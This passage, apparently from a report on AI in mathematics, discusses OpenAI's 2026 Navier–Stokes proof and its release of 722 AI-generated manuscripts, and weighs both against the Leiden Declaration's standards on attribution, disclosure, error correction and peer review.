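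In a sympathetic essay also called *The Leiden Declaration*, Isabel Dahlgren asks what universities will be for if research comes to depend on AI so expensive that much of the work moves to companies. She thinks they might become mainly teaching institutions, as they were in the 1800s. Public computing, which the declaration asks governments to fund, could keep some of that research in universities. If it doesn't, universities will need advice on how to teach mathematics alongside AI, on which the declaration makes no recommendation.

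## OpenAI's announcements of September and October 2026

OpenAI made its two largest mathematical announcements a few months after the Leiden Declaration came out. On 8 September 2026 it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and four weeks later it released 722 manuscripts in one day. The declaration does not bind companies, but it calls on them to meet the standards of academic research, so it is fair to ask how far OpenAI met those standards on attribution, disclosure, responsibility for errors and peer review.

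### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. They apply Newton's second law, under which force equals mass times acceleration, to every point of a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. In suitable units, the main equation for a fluid of constant density is

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇²*u* + *f*.

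Here *u* is the velocity at each point and time, and the left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The right side adds up the forces on the parcel: differences in the pressure *p*, friction inside the fluid (which depends on its viscosity *ν*), and any outside force *f*, such as the push of a propeller. A second equation rules out compression.

A fluid develops a finite-time singularity if its speed grows without bound before some fixed moment. A quantity *y* that grows at the rate *y*² behaves this way. If it starts at 1, it equals 1/(1 − *t*) at time *t*, so it reaches 2 at *t* = 0.5 and 100 at *t* = 0.99, and has no value at *t* = 1. A quantity that grows at the rate *y* also eventually passes every limit, but it is finite at every moment. The velocity appears twice in the term (*u* · ∇)*u*, much as *y* does in *y*², while viscosity smooths the motion out. Mathematicians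 had wondered for about 90 years whether viscosity always prevents a singularity.

The question is trivial if any outside force *f* is allowed. One can choose a motion whose speed becomes infinite, put it into the equation and solve for *f*. The force usually becomes infinite too, so the force itself has pushed the fluid to infinite speed. The problem is only interesting if *f* stays smooth, meaning it can be differentiated any number of times.

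Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton, a proof of any one of four statements solves the Navier–Stokes problem. Statements A and B are that a fluid with no outside force always keeps moving smoothly, in unlimited space (A) or in a pattern that repeats in space (B). Statements C and D are that some smooth starting motion and smooth force lead to a breakdown, in the same two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of C and D, with a formalization in Lean. In the proof, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion and produces a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a long, thin shape. The vortex's core shrinks as it speeds up, which keeps the energy finite. Several terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel precisely enough to keep the force smooth.

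This solves the prize problem as Fefferman wrote it, but leaves open the question many people associate with it, whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. A and C could both be true, because only C allows a force. Terence Tao wrote in his blog post *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that mathematicians now widely expect a breakdown in the unforced case too.

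Nobody has received the million dollars. The institute pays only after a solution has appeared in a recognised publication and mathematicians have accepted it for two years. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize. The practical consequences are small, since real fluids consist of molecules and cannot move infinitely fast.

### Twelve hours apart

OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after a related one by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had worked together privately using several companies' models. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved one of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, both teams relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain.

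Most specialists were using computer simulations to look for singularities and then proving that the computer's errors did not matter. Martínez-Zoroa worked without computers in his 2021 dissertation, which Córdoba supervised. Their method combines infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved solution with its own smooth force, into one solution with a singularity. The difficulty is that infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. For example, adding up waves that are each half as high and twice as frequent as the one before gives a curve with no finite slope anywhere.

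Córdoba (2025) and two co-authors proved a partial result for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluids that move because some parts are heavier than others. Their force has a first derivative but need not have a second. Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force completely smooth in *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, one of the three papers they released. In their solution, cold, heavy fluid lies above warm, light fluid. Any fluid that rises a little enters colder surroundings, so buoyancy pushes it up further, and this instability amplifies the layers.

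They also proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can break down under a smooth force. The table shows how the two efforts overlapped.

| Date (2026) | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August | Have a Lean-verified proof for the Euler equations | |
| 28 August | | Starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | | Hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and starts agents on all the open ones |
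| 5 September | | Agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours |
| 6 September | | Completes the Lean check and contacts Buckmaster and Alpöge |
| 7 September, just before midnight | Release three papers | |
| 8 September, morning | | Announces its proof |

OpenAI's staff gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, covering all four statements. Nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem and proved that the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used the coding assistant Codex to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received such help.

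### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his work with Alpöge, and whether their private Codex sessions could have played a role. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), he also alleged that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to remove Alpöge from authorship because Alpöge worked for a competitor, and that Bubeck asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all allegations about the proof's origins. Quanta found that the parties gave different accounts of their dealings with each other.

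OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed the pair's user data to solve the problem. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. The public evidence somewhat favours OpenAI on the mathematics. Anyone who tries all four of Fefferman's statements will try the forced ones, with or without knowledge of the pair's work, and OpenAI's Euler result is for the unforced case, which Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved. But outsiders can't inspect the training data, so they have to rely on OpenAI's own account for the rest.

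Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company started its effort after hearing a rumour that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem. The rumour helped because knowing that someone has succeeded, even without knowing how, is a reason to think that millions of dollars of computing may not be wasted.

The declaration's advice on training data mainly concerns published papers, but this dispute is about unfinished work, which mathematicians have usually been able to discuss with trusted colleagues. A researcher who tests an idea on a commercial model now has to consider that the provider has its own research programme. OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default, and people with personal accounts can opt out, so a university could protect its staff fairly easily by buying business accounts.

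The race also hurried Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had planned to spend longer on a readable account but brought the release forward after word of their progress reached OpenAI. Buckmaster apologised for one of the three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". The declaration blames market timelines for premature publicity by companies, but in this case they also led a professor to release a paper he thought was poor.

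### The Fields medallists' statement

On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists released a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026) announced it on social media and invited others to sign, as with the Leiden Declaration. He had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video in May. According to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, he now wrote that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society".

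The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, so the declaration's first threat, unreliable proofs, plays little part in their argument. Their argument would hold even if every proof were correct and cited everyone it should. Both they and the declaration object to companies using famous problems as benchmarks. The declaration objects mainly because this misleads the public about what commercial products can do, while the medallists argue that it harms mathematics itself, because solving problems is only a proxy for the real aim, "conceptual understanding and insight". They think the mass production of proofs endangers the community that pursues this aim.

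The declaration mentions the possible loss of understanding in one sentence, under its fifth threat. The medallists make it their central concern, as Timothy Gowers had in July. The declaration also expresses solidarity with other researchers and creative professions, and the medallists describe their case as part of "broader alignment issues" that affect all of society.

The declaration is more useful than the medallists' complaint to a mathematician who wants to know what to do now, because it has eleven recommendations for individuals. The complaint is about what companies do, so an author does nothing to resolve it by disclosing every prompt.

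András Juhász of Oxford disagrees with much of this criticism, though he does not name a particular statement. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits that he too fears for his job, but argues that people are confusing such fears with the purpose of research. He writes that mathematicians should preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but should not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He wants public mathematical knowledge to grow, whoever makes the discoveries.

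This is a fair challenge to anyone who wants companies to leave famous problems alone. A solved problem can still teach people something, as Fermat's Last Theorem has for three decades. But a correct proof adds little to understanding until somebody explains it, and the company that publishes it gets the publicity whether or not anyone does. The medallists therefore have a stronger case for demanding that companies help explain their proofs than for stopping them from solving problems.

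The reaction soon went beyond mathematics. On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent its president, Paul Nurse, an open letter titled *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). They expressed "extreme concern" about what that pace means for humanity and civilisation, and urged the society to declare an emergency. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that almost 200 researchers had signed by the next day. The signatories treated progress in mathematics as a warning about AI in general. This is a much larger claim than the working group's, which was mainly that AI endangers mathematics, with military and social harms as additional concerns. A proof about fluids is good evidence of how fast the technology is improving, but it can't show on its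 own how dangerous the technology will become.

### The advisory group

After the medallists' statement, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with the company to form an independent group instead and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced the group on 21 September, with the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton as its host. Its nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood.

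AGMAI's members take no payment and have no power over any company's decisions. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) responded to what he called a "torrent of misinformation" about the group. He wrote that members had signed nothing that limits what they may say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. Because of those requirements, members may know things about a release that they can't tell the mathematicians they represent.

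On the day the group launched, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* revealed that the new model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, without publishing the solutions. The group's first task was urgent because mathematicians working on any of those problems could not tell whether their work was already obsolete. The group asked the community how OpenAI should release the results and received over 600 replies.

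Its recommendations appeared on 29 September, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. It then gives advice for companies that carry on anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply: a preprint, a journal submission and talks. For papers that nobody understands yet, the company should

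- search the literature and cite earlier papers that contain the same ideas, even if its model found them independently
- rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematical paper
- put the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its chain of thought, the time taken and the estimated cost
- formalize the proofs as far as possible, or state clearly what remains unformalized
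- explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- help pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing non-profit institutions that decide who gets the money.

These rules are far more specific than the declaration's call to industry. They also fill a gap in the declaration, which assumes that every paper has a human author who can answer for it. The advisory group recognizes that a company may hold hundreds of proofs that none of its staff can explain.

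The rule on citations would settle many attribution disputes. Nobody outside OpenAI can establish whether its model took an argument from a paper or rediscovered it, but the rule applies the same way in both cases. The advice on Lean is also practical. The group asks for a challenge file, which contains the formal statement separately from the proof, so that a program can confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

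### The 722 manuscripts

A week later, OpenAI released its results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The 722 manuscripts contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems in fields including geometry, algebra and computer science. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took as much computing as ChatGPT Pro uses in about three hours of thinking. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

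This was very different from the Navier–Stokes proof, which took 10,000 agents and several million dollars. The model made publishable progress on about 9% of the problems, at a cost that a mathematics department could afford if OpenAI sold access. Its lack of publishable progress on the other 91% is just as informative, and OpenAI had published no comparable figure for the Erdős problems in May.

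About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, by the Xena Project's count. Readers have to check the other 400 or so themselves. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. One was about Weil classes, a well-known test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium problem. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions.

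Three papers out of 722 is a low error rate, but it covers only the first day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers and suspected there would be more. Human mathematicians also build on faulty results, but others usually have months or years to examine a theorem before much depends on it. OpenAI's model built on its own unchecked results within weeks, and the company published the whole chain of results at once.

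On the day of the withdrawals, the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release. Mathematicians had founded the group in early September to defend mathematics as a product of human thought. In a statement, the group argued that nobody had asked OpenAI for this work and that publishing over 700 documents at once was a display of power. It urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Tao reposted the statement, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). In July he had presented the declaration, which leaves decisions about such collaboration to each mathematician.

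### What the advisory group changed

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the advisory group with helping shape the October release. The group's influence is clearest in the figure of 4,000 attempted problems, the kind of information it had requested a week earlier. OpenAI also published Lean code, information about computing, and procedures for revising and citing the papers.

OpenAI followed other recommendations only in part. It put the papers in its own GitHub repository, but says it is still exploring community-hosted alternatives. The model has no public name and remains closed, which researchers criticised, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. OpenAI promised better citations, explanations and presentation in future releases, but the group had wanted companies to do as much of this as their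 models allowed before releasing anything. OpenAI also continued to test hard problems on closed models.

A week was hardly enough time to rewrite 722 papers. OpenAI could have released them in smaller batches, but the group had also asked it to publish significant results as soon as possible, and mathematicians were waiting to learn which problems were still open. These demands conflict, and no company could have fully met both with this many results.

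### Attribution and disclosure

OpenAI's record on attribution was mixed in September. It recognised Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority for the Euler equations with a smooth force and congratulated them. But its announcement did not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story, although its agents could read a stored copy of the internet and so had access to the relevant papers. Buckmaster's announcement credited the two Spanish mathematicians prominently and suggested that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Buckmaster and Alpöge had also relied on language models, so their example shows that AI-assisted authors can meet the declaration's standard even in a hurry.

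OpenAI promised to improve citations in future, which amounts to admitting that those in the October manuscripts need work. Specialists will have to find the omissions paper by paper, as nine mathematicians did for the unit distance proof, but very few of the 722 manuscripts will attract that many specialists.

OpenAI did better on disclosure. For Navier–Stokes it reported how many agents it used, how long they ran, and how its staff guided them. It also reported that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (word fragments). Bubeck gave an estimate of the cost, which OpenAI had left out of its May announcement about unit distances. In the October release, OpenAI added the number of problems attempted. Under the declaration, authors should disclose their tools and computing resources, and OpenAI now tells readers more about computing than many human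 authors do. But it didn't name the model, and nobody else can run the system, so other researchers still can't repeat the work.

### Responsibility for errors

OpenAI responded to its October errors by withdrawing the three papers within 24 hours. Each now carries a notice that explains the gap. A spokesperson said that the company welcomes scrutiny from mathematicians and withdraws papers it cannot repair.

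The declaration makes human authors responsible for a paper's correctness from the start, so prompt corrections are not enough. In its introduction to the repository, OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). The warning is honest, but it leaves much of the checking to readers. A mathematician who posted a dozen preprints with a note that some might be wrong would soon lose colleagues' trust. OpenAI met the declaration's standard much better with its Navier–Stokes proof, which it formalized before announcing.

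### Peer-reviewed publication

Under the heading "Insist on appropriate publication outlets", the declaration asks mathematical organisations to demand that results continue to appear in peer-reviewed journals, proceedings and books. It accepts press releases and blog posts in a supporting role, but not as a replacement for peer review. Both announcements fell short of this standard because OpenAI published the results on its own pages and no journal had reviewed them.

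Gowers thinks the journal system is not worth defending, because mathematicians already learn about almost all new work from arXiv, and journals add only a little prestige.

The Navier–Stokes proof supports him on correctness. Lean had checked every step before any referee could have seen it, so mathematicians needed only to confirm that the formal statement matched Fefferman's. But a referee would probably have asked why the announcement left out Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and an editor could have required a clear explanation before accepting the paper. The Clay institute's rules also require publication to win the prize, which gives journals a role that Lean can't take over.

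The October release is a harder case for defenders of journals. First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each short solution in June. At that pace, refereeing 722 manuscripts would take one person about 1,080 working days, or more than four years, and the work would fall to the specialists who already review everyone else's papers. Sending them all to journals would satisfy the declaration's wording but considerably worsen the pressure on peer review that the declaration also warns about. Posting them on arXiv would also have been difficult, given its new limit of two papers a month.

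The advisory group, which includes Gowers, proposed a compromise. Journals would be kept for papers that a mathematician understands and can defend. The rest would go into an independent repository with permanent identifiers, a record of every change and, ideally, space for comments. Referees would then see a result only after somebody had understood it well enough to write it up. This would save them time, but some correct results might wait in the repository for years because no one finds them interesting enough to explain.

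Other mathematicians have taken up similar ideas since June. According to Harvard CMSA, the October summit at Harvard recommended new publication formats for databases, interactive work and exposition. In the Netherlands, AIM's *AI4Math Workshop* on 4 December took the declaration and the medallists' statement as starting points, and its topics included "Overhaul publishing and reviewing". Jim Portegies, who had convened the group that wrote the declaration, was one of the workshop's organisers.
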